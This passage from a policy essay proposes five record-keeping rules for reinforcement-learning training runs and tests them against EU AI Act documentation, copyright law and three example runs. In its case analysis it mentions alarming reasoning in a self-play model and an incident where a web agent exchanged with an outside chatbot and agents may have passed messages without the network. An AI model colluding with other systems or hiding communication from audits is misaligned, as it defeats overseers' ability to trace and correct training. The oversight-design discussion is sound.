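1. Environments and rewards. The developer keeps a register with a custody entry for every environment and reward function, and gives the verifier a hash of each new entry the same day. The public sees a short description of the behaviour that each group of tasks rewarded.
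2. Judges and teachers. The developer names every model that scored an answer or supplied token probabilities, and keeps a custody entry for each.
3. Starting weights. Anyone who releases a model publishes the random seed or the names and hashes of all parent models. If the company does not know how a parent was trained, it must say so.
4. Rollouts. The developer keeps every rollout that affected an update, with its score and group, until five years after it withdraws the model. It also lists the rollouts it discarded and the rule for discarding them.
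5. Tool traffic. A boundary recorder hashes each query and response, and the developer keeps the full text for the verifier to inspect.

The verifier would then re-execute randomly chosen steps, which exposes widespread falsification but will usually miss a single altered step. The third rule should apply to everyone, because complying takes a few lines. The others could apply only above a computing threshold that counts rollouts, so that a student who fine-tunes a small model does not need to keep a five-year archive.

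Most of this would fit better in the documentation for regulators than in the public summary. The Act requires a summary of training "content", and a court might not accept that a grading program is content. The European Commission says the separate technical documentation covers the training process, so environments and rewards fit more naturally there. The Commission also says it will review the summary template in light of experience, so it could still add a field for the model's own rollouts.

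Keeping the details confidential would only partly answer the trade-secret objection, because a verifier's staff could leak the register or later work for a competitor. The costs would fall most heavily on medium-sized developers, which have fewer customers to spread them over than large ones do.

### Trying the draft on three runs

In a self-play run such as Absolute Zero, one model writes and solves its own programming questions. The register would contain the Python interpreter and the reward formula, the archive would contain every question and answer, and the traffic record would be nearly empty. A verifier could repeat any step. Under the EU template, the developer could describe all this in a sentence or two. The draft would also make it possible to trace the occasional alarming reasoning in the Llama version to the step where it began, but it would reveal less about the cause, because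 the history of the starting weights would end at a pretrained model.

Cowsik and colleagues' run began from random weights, so in principle its record could be complete. Even a complete record would not list what the model had learned, and the verifier would have to test the finished model to find out.

OpenAI's September 2026 incident is a demanding test for the records of a live-web run. The traffic record would include the agent's exchange with the outside chatbot, and the archive would show whether that rollout entered a batch. Neither would reveal the other company's training of the chatbot or any messages that agents passed without using the network.

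The fifth rule also creates a legal problem. EU copyright law lets companies copy web pages for data mining unless the owner objects, but they may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. Keeping them for five more years for a verifier to inspect might fall outside that permission. The pages can also contain personal details that people later have a right to have deleted. Lawmakers would need to write an exception for sealed archives, with strict limits on who may open them, or accept that some of the evidence will be deleted.

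The last case is a company that fine-tunes a foreign checkpoint. Under the current guidelines, it would usually have no obligations. The draft would make it publish the parent's name and hash, and also record its own rollouts and rewards if its run was large enough. The rule should also cover private purchases. Both EU forms refer to parent models already on the market, so on a literal reading, a company that bought an unreleased checkpoint from a foreign developer might not have to name it.

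The company might truthfully write "unknown" for everything that happened before it received the weights. Even if the rules required a full history only for newer parent models, a verifier could not compel a developer outside its jurisdiction to supply one. If that developer refuses, the regulator has to either keep the model off the market or admit it based on tests alone. Hospitals or schools might already depend on products built on the same weights, so keeping the model off the market would be disruptive.
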